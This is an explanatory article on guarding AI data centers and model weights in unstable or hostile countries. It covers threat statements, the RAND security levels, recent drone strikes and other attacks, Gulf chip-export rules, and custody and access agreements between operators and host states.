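# Guarding AI Hardware in Unstable and Hostile Places

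## What has to be guarded, and what a hostile place changes

Guarding AI hardware means keeping the machines that train and run artificial intelligence working and in their owner's possession, including in places where crowds, saboteurs, armed groups or governments may try to damage or take them. Most of these machines are in data centers, large buildings that hold rows of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. An AI data center differs from an ordinary one mainly in its accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). The accelerators and the servers, network, power and cooling around them are usually called AI compute. The model itself consists of numbers called model weights, which training produces and which are stored as files on disks and in memory, so anyone who copies the weights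 has the model.

Data-center operators have long had fences and guards, but for years many considered physical security a solved problem, according to Kleyman's *The New Front Line* (2026), an article for the trade association AFCOM. Recent attacks have challenged that view. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026, and there has been violence in quieter places too. In Indianapolis, someone shot at the home of an official who had backed a local data center, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026).

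### From the grid connection to the chip

The largest AI sites need electricity on the scale of a gigawatt, roughly what a big nuclear reactor produces. It arrives over high-voltage lines, and transformers lower the voltage in steps. Batteries and generators supply power if the grid fails. Some American developers now put a dedicated power plant beside the data center because a grid connection can take years, according to *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a Brookings scoping paper.

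Almost all of this electricity turns into heat inside the machines, and a liquid has to carry it out. NVIDIA, the leading designer of accelerators, describes a layout in which water at 41 °C feeds coolant distribution units, which supply the racks with coolant at 45 °C. At that temperature, outdoor radiators can shed the heat in many climates with little need for compressors. The computing trays in NVIDIA's newest racks have no fans, so if the liquid stops flowing, air can't cool the machines instead and they have to shut down.

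Short copper links connect the accelerators within a rack, and a second high-speed network connects the racks, so that thousands of chips can work on one model. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, divides a site's computers into four zones for computing, storage, outside access, and management. The management zone deserves more of a guard's attention than its size suggests, because administrators configure the whole system from there.

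The rack is the cabinet that holds all this, and buyers increasingly order AI machines by the rack. NVIDIA's current model, the Vera Rubin NVL72, contains 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, nine more trays of switches, some 5,000 copper cables and 1.3 million components in all. It weighs roughly 4,000 pounds, or 1.8 tonnes. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, plans from a server manufacturer, allows for 227 kilowatts per rack. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the Taiwanese competitor Gigabyte, lists up to 240 kilowatts, and Gigabyte's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists up to 140 for the previous generation. Each rack also has capacitors that store 400 joules per GPU to smooth out swings in power demand. At 227 kilowatts this lasts about an eighth of a second, so for anything longer the rack depends on equipment elsewhere on the site.

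A single rack costs millions of dollars, but the exact price is uncertain, and NVIDIA has never confirmed one. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* quotes $5 million to $7 million per rack, including about $1 million of storage, from one unnamed source. Edser's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* reports an outside estimate somewhat above that range, with more than $2 million of it for memory.

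Operators rarely publish how many racks a site holds, but the manufacturers' figures allow an estimate. Supermicro fits 1,152 GPUs, or 16 racks, into a 5-megawatt unit, and repeats that unit up to a gigawatt. The rest of the table is calculated by multiplication, using NVIDIA's figure for weight and the quotes from Tom's Hardware.

| | One rack | 5 MW unit | 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 1,152 | 230,400 |
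| GPU racks | 1 | 16 | 3,200 |
| Weight of the GPU racks | 1.8 t | 29 t | 5,800 t |
| Price at the quoted range | $5–7 million | $80–112 million | $16–22 billion |

The true number of racks would be higher. In NVIDIA's reference design, every 16 racks of these GPUs come with 24 more for storage, networking and other processors.

### Stopping, taking and using

An attacker can stop the machines without getting near a chip. According to Brookings, disabling the transformers, the generators or the cooling can be enough to take a large cluster offline. The transformers stand outside the data hall, so locked racks don't protect them. Distance helps, as do solid walls around the plant, a second supply, spare parts in store, and failover, which means moving the work to machines elsewhere. Operators have some practice with smaller losses, because hardware in a big AI cluster fails daily and sometimes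 hourly, as Guo and Tomlinson report. One failed computer can halt a training run that has lasted weeks. Operators' software therefore saves the state of the run at intervals, called checkpoints, and works around the faulty part, but it cannot work around a missing transformer.

Theft depends on what a person can carry. Brookings points out that standalone accelerators such as NVIDIA's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's WSE-3 is much harder to steal. A Vera Rubin rack weighs about as much as a pickup truck, but a thief could take a single tray, since NVIDIA designs its newer racks so that technicians can service them quickly, tray by tray. One compute tray is worth around $300,000 at the quoted prices. A site that fears theft has to control who reaches the racks and check what leaves the building, because a thick outer wall does neither.

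Weights are harder to watch than chips because a thief can copy them without removing the original. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that draws on 21 experts, gives two reasons they can still be defended. They run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or pass them on by word of mouth, and their size makes a covert transfer harder. Guo and Tomlinson mention limits on how fast data may leave a high-security site. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes eleven and a half days to get out. A rate limit does not stop someone from carrying out a disk, however, so weights need physical protection as well as network protection. A stolen machine may also contain weights. The fast memory beside the accelerators, which holds the weights while a model runs, loses its contents without power, but the rack's flash storage does not, so a thief who takes the rack also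 gets any data the owner left there unencrypted.

Some attackers want to take over the site and keep it running. A government might order the operator to run the state's own models on the machines, or send its own people in to do so. Governments may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations, as Brookings notes, and even close allies differ in how far those powers go. An attacker of this kind has good reason not to damage the electrical transformers. The operator cannot turn to the police if they are enforcing the government's order. The remaining protection comes from what the attacker lacks, such as trained technicians, replacement parts, and the cryptographic keys that properly prepared machines need to work. The public record seems to contain no AI data center that an armed group or a government has seized and then run, so the case for planning against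 it rests on reasoning about motive and law.

These protections can conflict. A mechanism that wipes or locks the machines when an intruder opens them hinders thieves and occupiers, but it also gives saboteurs a new way to stop the site. Spare copies of the weights in other places keep the work going after an attack, but each copy is one more thing to steal. An owner has to decide which loss would be worst before spending much on any protection.

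### Custody, guarding and access control

Custody means holding equipment under one's own control and being able to show who has had access to it. A company can own every server in a hall but have little custody of them if the hall belongs to a landlord whose technicians come and go at night. Guarding is the work of people who watch a site and go to stop intruders or call others to do so. Access control is the set of rules and devices that determine who may reach which equipment, and when.

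Kleyman's list of the industry's usual measures fits these headings fairly well. Guards and cameras belong to guarding. Badges, locked cages and mantraps (pairs of doors of which only one opens at a time) belong to access control. Logs and chain-of-custody records let an owner prove custody afterwards. A site can be strong in one area and weak in another. Alert guards will let in a malicious contractor who has a valid badge, and good logs will record a burglary but won't stop it if nobody acts on them.

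Physical security has a standard sequence for dealing with intruders. IBM's *データセンター・セキュリティーとは*, a Japanese-language explainer on data-center security, gives the version from the Open Compute Project, a nonprofit through which companies share data-center designs: deter, detect, delay, respond. Deterrence persuades some attackers not to try. Detection means that a sensor, camera or person notices the attempt while it is under way. Delay is how long doors, walls and cages hold up the intruder after detection. Response is the arrival of people who can stop the intruder. These people are called the response force, and may be private guards, police or soldiers.

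Alarms, barriers and responders depend on one another. An alarm that nobody answers only records the break-in, and without an alarm, an intruder has as long as it takes to get through even a strong door. Once the alarm sounds, the barriers must therefore hold for longer than the response force needs to arrive. This sequence gives much less protection against an attack that never enters the building, such as one on an outlying substation, because the damage may be complete before anyone could respond.

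No finished standard applies these ideas to AI data centers as a whole. The draft by Guo and Tomlinson covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, building, power and cooling plant, supply chain and staff to a companion effort.

### When the usual help does not come

An ordinary data center can get by with a modest guard force because most of its security comes from its surroundings. Police answer alarms, technicians drive in for their shifts, courts enforce the lease, and couriers deliver parts. A place is unstable if some of this support may fail, and hostile if someone with real power there wants to stop the site or take it for themselves. The two often occur together, but a calm, well-run country can be hostile to a particular owner.

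Commercial designs usually assume that the last step in the sequence, the response, will come from public police who are nearby and paid for by others. If the police are busy elsewhere in a riot, or have stopped coming to work, nobody will come to stop the intruder, however long the walls delay them. The owner must then either keep a response force on the site, with the legal trouble that armed private guards bring, or plan on losing the building and limit what an intruder can gain from it.

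When staff cannot reach the site, the harm comes more slowly. Hardware in a large cluster fails every day, so technicians are needed on site, including someone who can interpret a pressure drop in a cooling loop. A roadblock can therefore cause a site to break down even if nobody attacks it. Neither a lack of police nor a lack of staff is well documented at an AI data center, so planners have to rely on what is known about how such sites run.

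The host state, the state on whose territory the equipment stands, is a harder problem because it is normally part of the defense. It commands the police and the army, and its laws decide what private guards may do. If it becomes the threat, the owner loses the response force and faces an opponent that may not need to break in. Brookings describes a more gradual danger. Once a company has invested billions in a country, moving out is expensive, and the government can use that as leverage in a dispute without touching the equipment. A treaty or contract may reduce these political risks, but it can't guarantee protection against missiles or militias, because even a friendly host may be unable to keep the site safe.

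A site also depends on a supply of spare parts, which is easy to overlook. The parts of a Vera Rubin rack come from more than 80 suppliers in at least 20 countries, according to Shein (2026), in *Nvidia's Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge*, so a closed port or a new sanction can cut off a site that nobody has attacked. NVIDIA's racks let technicians swap a switch tray while the rest keeps running, but only if the site has a spare tray. Heavier equipment has supply bottlenecks too. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, names copper, transformer steel, and optical components as materials whose disruption would slow both civilian and military computing. IBM warns that fire or flood can close a data center for months and possibly years, and a site that cannot get replacement parts could stay closed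 longer.

The owner has one cheap precaution against all four troubles, which is to send an encrypted copy of the weights abroad while things are still quiet. No cheap precaution exists for the chips. Over a connection of ten gigabits per second, a terabyte reaches another country in about thirteen minutes. With a copy abroad, the owner can lose the whole site and keep the model. The owner can also erase the copy on site when intruders are about to get in, which no sensible owner would do with the only copy. If the model is still in training, losing the site also means losing whatever the model has learned since the last checkpoint was sent away.

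The copy abroad does not stop a thief from taking the one at home, and it cannot run without accelerators. The owner cannot send accelerators ahead and keep using them where they are. Evacuating a gigawatt site would mean disconnecting thousands of racks from power and coolant, trucking out about 5,800 tonnes of them, and finding another building with a gigawatt of spare power.

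## Deciding which attackers to plan for

No site can withstand every attacker, so an owner has to decide in advance which ones it will try to stop. A threat statement records that decision. It describes the attackers the site must withstand, including how many there are, what they carry, who helps them from inside and what they want. The owner can then check every later purchase, from fences to guards, against the statement. Nuclear regulators, who have been writing such documents the longest, call them design basis threats.

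### Writing the statement

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) is a step-by-step guide for governments and nuclear operators, but an AI company can borrow most of the method.

Planners start by listing everyone who might plausibly attack, drawing on police, intelligence services, the operator's own incident reports and attacks on other infrastructure. For an AI site, the list should include protesters, thieves, lone saboteurs, insiders (people with authorized access who misuse it), armed groups, regular troops, and attackers who strike from a distance with drones or missiles.

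The owner then removes from the list any attackers who could not do serious harm. Nuclear operators measure harm by the release of radiation, but an AI company has to choose its own measure, such as losing the weights or a month of service. The owner may also remove attackers with no apparent motive, but the IAEA urges caution with highly capable ones, because information about their intentions may be poor. It also warns against removing an attacker because the present fence would stop them. An operator might later take down the fence because the threat statement lists nobody it is needed to stop. The owner should record the reason for each exclusion and review it when new information arrives.

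Each remaining attacker needs a description. The IAEA's model table has one column for armed attackers and one for unarmed, with blanks for their number, funding, tools, weapons, route, and willingness to kill or die. Inside help can be passive, such as sharing a floor plan, or active, such as opening a gate. The features have to be ones that could occur together, because no real attacker has the worst trait of every group. Planners then raise the figures to be cautious or lower them to limit costs. For a new building, the IAEA suggests considering a stronger attacker than current evidence supports, because upgrades cost more once a site is running.

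Finally, the owner decides who has to deal with each attacker. The site can either defeat attackers, stopping them with its own resources before they achieve their aim, or delay them until a response force arrives from outside. Every "delay" entry therefore needs a time beside it. Above a certain level of capability, the IAEA gives the main responsibility to the state, though the operator may still help to limit the damage. American nuclear rules allow both defeat and delay. The NRC, the country's nuclear regulator, requires operators to defend against the stated threat "with high assurance", but some of them may rely on police to intercept the attackers, according to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile.

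The public version of the American nuclear statement is *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. It describes attackers with military training who are willing to die, know which equipment to hit and can enter at several points at once. They have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and knowledgeable inside help. It also lists vehicle bombs, an internal threat and cyberattack, but gives no number of attackers. The IAEA recommends protecting a detailed statement as sensitive information, since an attacker could learn from it how much force is enough.

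### What RAND's security levels leave out

AI developers often discuss security using a different scale, from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by ability, and defined a security level for each class. A developer at a given level should be able to stop attackers in that class or any lower one from stealing its weights.

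| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

These levels grade protection against theft. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracked passwords and bribery to an armed break-in and a military takeover, and asked experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It did not cover a model's integrity (whether anyone has tampered with it) or availability (whether it runs when needed). A site could therefore meet SL5 and still lose power after someone wrecked its electrical transformers. A government that seized the building and found only encrypted disks would have the chips but not the model.

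The scale has another limit for physical security, because each of RAND's classes has all the abilities of the classes below it, and physical attackers can't be ranked that way. A crowd can burn down a substation without being able to break into a server. RAND also assumes, for most of its analysis of states, that a foreign government is trying to steal in secret. It warns that developers will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. An owner in a hostile place can use the levels to set its protection of the weights, but it still needs a threat statement for the site.

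### Whether states will sabotage rival projects

Almost every site should plan for thieves, but it is less obvious which should plan for a foreign state. One theory implies that any site training leading models should. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project, or threaten to, if the project could give the rival a decisive military advantage. It argues that because every government expects this, none dares to race ahead. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

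Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the theory depends on governments being able to see how far their rivals have got and to disrupt the work. They think both conditions probably hold today, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. If that changed, a government might miss a rival's project or be unable to stop it. They also doubt that the arrangement would be stable, and they rate its risk of war as high, since one act of sabotage can provoke another. Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development. They are therefore comparing the theory with a policy they prefer, but their objections don't depend on that preference.

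They also point out that the deterrent would require security strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to spy on the site and sabotage it. An operator that made its site proof against foreign governments would weaken the deterrent. The record of attacks can't settle the matter either, because there are no attacks to count when a threat succeeds.

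However, states have simpler reasons to attack, which don't depend on a theory about superintelligence. After the March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible military targets in the Gulf. It also threatened a $30 billion data center in the United Arab Emirates, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, but did not carry out the threat. The buildings were valuable, belonged to companies from a country hostile to Iran, and stood within range.

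The same article describes a model of such rivalry by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory. A rival can attack chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers, and cyberattacks can damage them while leaving less evidence of who was responsible. The model is qualitative and gives no probabilities. An owner should list a state attacker if the site is within reach of a hostile state's weapons, or if the host state might become hostile. The sabotage theory is a further reason to do so only for the few sites that train leading models.

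### The American record

Owners can use surveys and a handful of cases to judge how likely an attack is. The most quoted figure comes from AFCOM's 2026 survey, in which 61% of respondents put human threats, internal or external, among their top concerns. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, was named by 58%. Kleyman reports that human threats led for the first time in ten years. Respondents must have been able to name more than one concern, because the two figures add up to more than 100%, so the 61% does not support Bloomberg Government's description of more than half of respondents calling human threats the biggest risk. AFCOM's 2025 survey asked for the top five concerns, according to Business Wire.

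AFCOM's *State of the Data Center 2026 Executive Summary* (2026) describes its respondents only as data center professionals. They reported what worried them rather than what had happened to them, and the category covers both a dishonest technician and a gunman at the gate. A lead of three points could also be due to chance if only a few hundred people answered. The survey is better evidence of what operators are doing about security. According to Kleyman, 84% had changed their physical security requirements in the previous one to two years, most often by adding surveillance, vetting contractors more strictly and strengthening the perimeter.

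A threat statement that covers only the data center site would not cover attacks like the one in Indianapolis on April 6, 2026. Someone fired about 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilor, while he and his eight-year-old son were inside, according to Fox News' *Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center* (2026). Days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a half-billion-dollar data center that Gibson supported. The attacker left a note reading "No data centers", and the police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident", according to Wu's *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*. Police had not publicly identified a suspect when IBTimes UK published *Home of US Politician Supporting Data Centres Shot*. That article also cites Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University and says data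 centers have increasingly become a target for extremists with anti-technology, anti-government and environmental grievances.

In an earlier plot, in 2021, a Texas man planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers. He hoped to "kill off about 70 percent of the internet", according to *Dateline Ashburn* (Marx, 2025), and was caught when he tried to get the explosive from an undercover federal agent. His case is good evidence that some people want to attack data centers, but weak evidence that they can, since he never had a working bomb. Thieves have been more successful. Marx describes two masked men who robbed a Chicago data center with a power saw in the 2000s, and a London gang that posed as police officers in 2007 and stole more than $4 million in equipment.

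Cybersecurity professionals told Bloomberg Government that the FBI has increased its outreach to data-center operators about physical and digital threats. The outreach shows official concern, but not how many plots there are. The Trump administration has given no sign of wanting security rules specific to data centers, so each American owner still decides which attackers to plan for.

These few cases show that certain kinds of attacker exist and roughly what they bring, but not how often they attack. Suppose that 1,000 similar sites had gone five years without an armed assault. A standard rule of thumb for events that have not yet happened is to divide three by the number of site-years, here 5,000, which gives an upper limit of about one assault per 1,700 site-years with 95% confidence. That is a small risk for a single site, but the calculation only holds for sites like those counted. A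 decade without an assault in Virginia is very weak evidence of the risk in a capital where the police may stop answering calls. The record is also incomplete, since companies have reasons to keep burglaries quiet. In an unstable city, what has happened to nearby banks, telephone exchanges and substations is better evidence.

### A site near a restless capital

This example uses an invented 20-megawatt site on the edge of a capital where protests turn violent most years. At the density Supermicro plans for, the site would hold about 4,600 GPUs in 64 racks, worth roughly $320 million to $450 million at the quoted prices. Police normally arrive within 20 minutes, but on riot days they take three hours. The figures in the table are illustrative judgments that a real owner would replace with local evidence.

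| Attacker | People | Tools | Inside help | Aim | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters | 300, of whom 20 try to enter | Bolt cutters, fire | None | Publicity, stopping work | Operator delays for 3 hours |
| Thieves | 4 | Van, power saw, stolen badge | Passive: a contractor who describes the layout | Compute trays to sell | Operator defeats |
| Lone saboteur | 1 | Car, homemade bomb | None | Cutting power or cooling | Operator defeats |
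| Insider | 1 | Own badge and password | The attacker is the insider | Copying weights, damaging machines | Operator defeats |
| Armed group | 12 | Rifles, explosives, two trucks | Active: a guard who opens a gate | Looting or destruction | Operator delays for 3 hours |
| Foreign troops | 100 or more | Armored vehicles | None needed | Capturing the site | Host state defends |
| Host state's own troops | 100 or more | Armored vehicles, a legal order | Staff who obey the order | Running the site themselves | Nobody; operator limits what they gain |
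| Remote air attack | None on site | Drones, missiles | None needed | Destruction | Host state defends; operator limits damage |

Two men were enough in Chicago, so planning for four thieves allows some margin. If they drove off with ten compute trays, they would have around $3 million of hardware, which justifies spending money to stop them.

The armed group is the hardest attacker in the table to plan for. An ordinary building won't hold up twelve people with explosives for three hours, so the site can't rely on delay, even if the table lists it. On a riot day, the site has no defense against this group unless the owner pays for its own response force or gets a firm promise of faster help from the army. The remaining option is to plan on losing the building.

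The row for the host state's own troops has no equivalent in the nuclear guidance, which assumes the state is on the operator's side. Against those troops, the owner can only plan to reduce what they would gain, for instance by keeping the encryption keys abroad.

Different kinds of attackers may also arrive together. During a riot, thieves could follow protesters through a broken fence while the police are busy elsewhere. The IAEA recommends turning the statement into attack scenarios that cover such combinations, each with a route, the time needed to get through every barrier, and the chance of detection. It also suggests defining higher alert levels in advance, with extra measures for each. At this site, staff might send contractors home for a planned march and send the latest model checkpoint abroad as soon as the police withdraw.

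### When the statement becomes a ceiling

An owner may defend only against the number of attackers in the threat statement, which leaves the site open to a larger group. American nuclear plants had this problem in the 1990s. Their statement assumed three attackers and one passive insider and had hardly changed since the 1970s, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The conventional wisdom was that intelligence agencies would detect any larger conspiracy and that terrorists were unwilling to die. Then nearly 20 suicidal attackers took part in the September 11 plot. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that the NRC later rewrote the statement to cover attacks by land, water and internet, but not by air.

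An operator can prepare for attackers it is not expected to stop. In 2009 the NRC required reactors to have fire mitigation strategies and procedures for specific aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). Nobody expected plant guards to bring down an airliner, but the staff had to be ready for one. A data center can prepare for missiles in the same way, with failover and a copy of the weights at another site. If an owner doesn't write down which attackers it plans to stop, its budget still sets a limit, and nobody can check whether that limit is high enough.

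The reply works only if someone keeps the statement up to date. The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, and another after any event that changes the threat. Reviews alone are not enough. The NRC says it regularly reviews its statements, which date from 1979, yet they still assumed three attackers in the 1990s and added the vehicle bomb only after the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center. It is safer to ask at every review what a slightly stronger attacker would achieve. If a fifth thief would mean losing only a few more trays, the owner can keep planning for four. But if one more insider would mean losing the weights, the owner should strengthen the site without waiting for evidence that such an attacker exists.

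## Choosing the site and settling who holds custody

The choice of country settles much of the threat statement, since it determines which police answer the alarm, which armies are within range and which government can give the operator orders. Operators usually look for cheap power and quick permits, and host states compete for the investment. The operator's home state, where it has its headquarters, may have a veto. The United States has a strong veto because companies need its permission to send advanced American chips to many countries. Governments can also reach an agreement first and let companies build under it, as the US did with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia in 2025.

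### The dispute over the Gulf

The best-known project under these agreements is a campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 5 gigawatts. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), work on the first gigawatt began in May 2025, and G42, the main Emirati AI company, leads the consortium.

The commercial case for such sites depends on electricity and money. American developers face long waits for grid connections, and some counties have now stopped approving data centers. Brookings notes that the Gulf states offer cheap energy, permissive siting rules and state funds that invest in AI developers. Companies also want some machines near their users, because distance slows the answering of queries (inference). Distance matters much less for training, so the case for training in the Gulf depends on power and capital alone.

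The diplomatic case for putting chips in the Gulf is about competing with China. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that leadership in AI depends on the total compute a country can draw on, so the US should add its partners' capacity to its own. But a chip in Abu Dhabi adds to US capacity only while American companies can use it, and they are most likely to lose access in a war or a dispute with the host. The hosts have their own reasons to take part. Andrew Leber, a political scientist quoted by Fortune (2025), says that becoming part of Silicon Valley's production process would put Saudi Arabia nearer the center of the world economy.

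Brookings raises serious security objections to foreign hosting, though it does not call it unacceptable. A frontier site concentrates so much value in one place that losing it could quickly become a strategic setback. Another problem is dependence, which Brookings compares, with reservations, to the world's reliance on chip factories in Taiwan. If the leading training sites were abroad and slow to replace, the US might become committed to defending them.

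The damage from the March 2026 strikes on Amazon went beyond broken walls. The drones cut the power, and the fire-suppression systems then soaked some of the equipment. Six months later Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its UAE zones, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). (A zone is a group of data centers meant to fail separately from the others.)

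Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the war was no reason to stop building, because Ukraine has expanded its computing under constant attack. But Russian strikes on data centers and internet providers in Kyiv in late September disrupted service for around 100,000 households, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Putin orders Russian data centers to reserve capacity*. The comparison is also only partly reassuring because a country can keep its services running by spreading them over many modest buildings, whereas a gigawatt campus is a single large target.

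Most of the proposed conditions concern which workloads may run in which countries. Brookings wants governments to decide this after considering the host's laws, its alignment with the US and who operates the site. The Middle East Institute wants Washington to publish the security requirements it attaches to Gulf chip sales, which would let outsiders judge them. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, recommends a general framework to replace separate deals.

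Sorting by workload makes sense, but the usual division between training and inference doesn't quite work, because inference machines also need the weights and a thief can steal a finished model from them. The safest work to send abroad is inference with open-weight models, whose files anyone can already download. Next is inference with models whose theft the owner could tolerate. Training the newest model abroad is the hardest to defend, since an attack could both expose the weights and stop the run.

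### What Washington currently allows

The UAE has the better terms. Under a rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), its government agencies have been able to receive advanced AI chips without a license since July 10, 2026, as have eight American companies and their subsidiaries, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Google. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same access, but theirs expires on April 6, 2027 unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, decides otherwise. After that date they must either have become US companies, a term the rule does not define, or apply again. Other companies in the country, including those the Emirati state owns, still need a license or individual approval.

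The rule also lets the eight American companies bring in security equipment for their data centers, such as thermal cameras, under a general exception.

These terms followed a war in which the UAE flew dozens of airstrikes against Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles before Washington changed its status, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips*. The alliance that won the UAE its chips therefore also gives Iran a reason to attack the buildings that house them. The terms could change for domestic reasons too. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture for $500 million, and Democratic lawmakers promised before the November 2026 elections to investigate whether the purchase affected chip approvals. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

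Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, has a license to buy up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements that BIS monitors, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Washington can revoke the license. If each chip counts as one GPU, the chips would fill about 490 racks and need about 70 megawatts. Humain has announced plans for up to 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs in Saudi Arabia and the US together, so the license covers about 6% of that number.

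The US tightened its rules again on November 19, 2026. Chips for the UAE still need a license unless every party is on the approved list, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rules also require a license for chips going to any data center in the world that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or other arms-embargoed countries. If a foreign data center starts serving such customers after its chips are already running, it needs US permission to continue, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

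### Choosing the ground

Russian companies that relied on distance from the border to protect their data centers found it was not enough. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit data-center sites in six regions of European Russia. One site, about 500 kilometers from Ukraine, belonged to the technology company Yandex, which shut it down completely after a strike on October 11. Ukraine attacked it again five days later. The Russian government has since discussed putting data centers underground.

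Host states have their own preferences about where data centers go. In December 2025 President Vladimir Putin told his government to propose data-center sites in regions that could have spare electricity, including places with large coal and gas reserves far from transport links, according to Vedomosti's *Путин поручил проработать размещение ЦОДов* (2025). A remote site is harder for a crowd to reach, but also harder for technicians, police and deliveries of spare transformers. The operator would have to house staff there, stock more parts and pay for guards who can manage longer without help.

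Washington has left this choice to others. Its July rule approves companies and not sites, so G42 may put its chips anywhere in the Emirates that it and the Emirati government agree on. An operator should therefore ask for the things nobody else will insist on, such as:

- a plot away from military bases and government ministries, which attract both missiles and protesters;
- two power lines that don't share a substation;
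- a second road out;
- a police or army post whose travel time someone has measured on a bad day.

The location of the backup site matters just as much. Yevgeny Svidersky of the cloud company ITGlobal.com says Russian firms now want a backup site that shares neither network nor power supply with the main one, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026). Failover depends on capacity reserved in advance, and many of these firms started looking too late. Moscow reportedly has about 50 megawatts of unused data-center capacity, and industry sources estimate that nearly 90% of Russia's cloud resources are taken. Some firms are turning to Kazakhstan and Belarus.

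### Building, chips and guards

Once the operator has a plot, it needs a custody agreement. This is a contract, or a set of them, that settles who owns each part of the site, who may enter and who may give which orders.

A local landlord knows the permit offices and may already have a power connection. A host government is also less likely to harass a company whose shareholders include its own officials. G42's controlling figure, for example, is the UAE's national security adviser, who is also the president's brother. But the landlord's technicians will have keys, and the government may learn whatever the landlord knows. An operator that owns the building can vet the technicians and thicken the walls without a landlord's permission, but it has invested more money and so has more to lose in a dispute. A joint company shares that cost, but it usually gives each partner a right to information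 the other would prefer to keep private.

The case for the operator owning the chips is stronger. Whoever owns them can decide what runs on them, insist on its own locks, and remove them when the lease ends. A host state may still want to own some, so that its hospitals and ministries don't depend on a foreign company's goodwill. It makes sense to keep those in a separate hall with separate guards. The home state rarely needs to own any, since export law gives it some control over chips that others own. Under the American rules, transferring controlled chips to another company inside the same country can require a license, just as shipping them there did. A government that seized such chips would break American law and could expect trouble buying more chips or getting parts. That might deter a seizure, but it would not restore the operator's access to the site after one.

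Export law can also hinder an evacuation. Moving the chips from the UAE to a neighboring country counts as a reexport, which may need American approval. An operator that plans to evacuate equipment should ask for approval before a crisis, because officials are unlikely to process a license in the few hours before a road closes.

In practice, the operator and the host state have to share the guarding. The operator's own guards know which doors matter and can stop a thief carrying a server tray. In most places, only the host state can break up a riot, fight an armed group or shoot down a missile. Troops from the operator's home state would be the most loyal defenders against a hostile host, but they can't be there without the host's consent, and their presence might turn a commercial building into a military target. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they struck Amazon's site in Bahrain because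 it gave the US military intelligence support. Stationing troops at a site would make such a claim easier to believe, whether or not it was true.

Usually, private guards work inside the fence and public forces work outside it. The agreement should specify who calls the police, who commands once they arrive, and whether they may enter the data hall. Without that last clause, officers called to deal with burglars could end up unsupervised among the racks.

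### Who may enter, and who may order a shutdown

The operator should control the everyday entry list because it has the most to lose if the wrong person gets in. Host officials will have legitimate reasons to enter, such as fire inspections, and the home state, as the exporter, will want to check that the chips are still where the buyer said they would be. BIS already keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with Emirati authorities against smuggling. The agreement can give both governments the right to visit with notice and an escort, but not to connect anything to the machines. Firefighters need a separate rule because they can't wait for an escort in an emergency.

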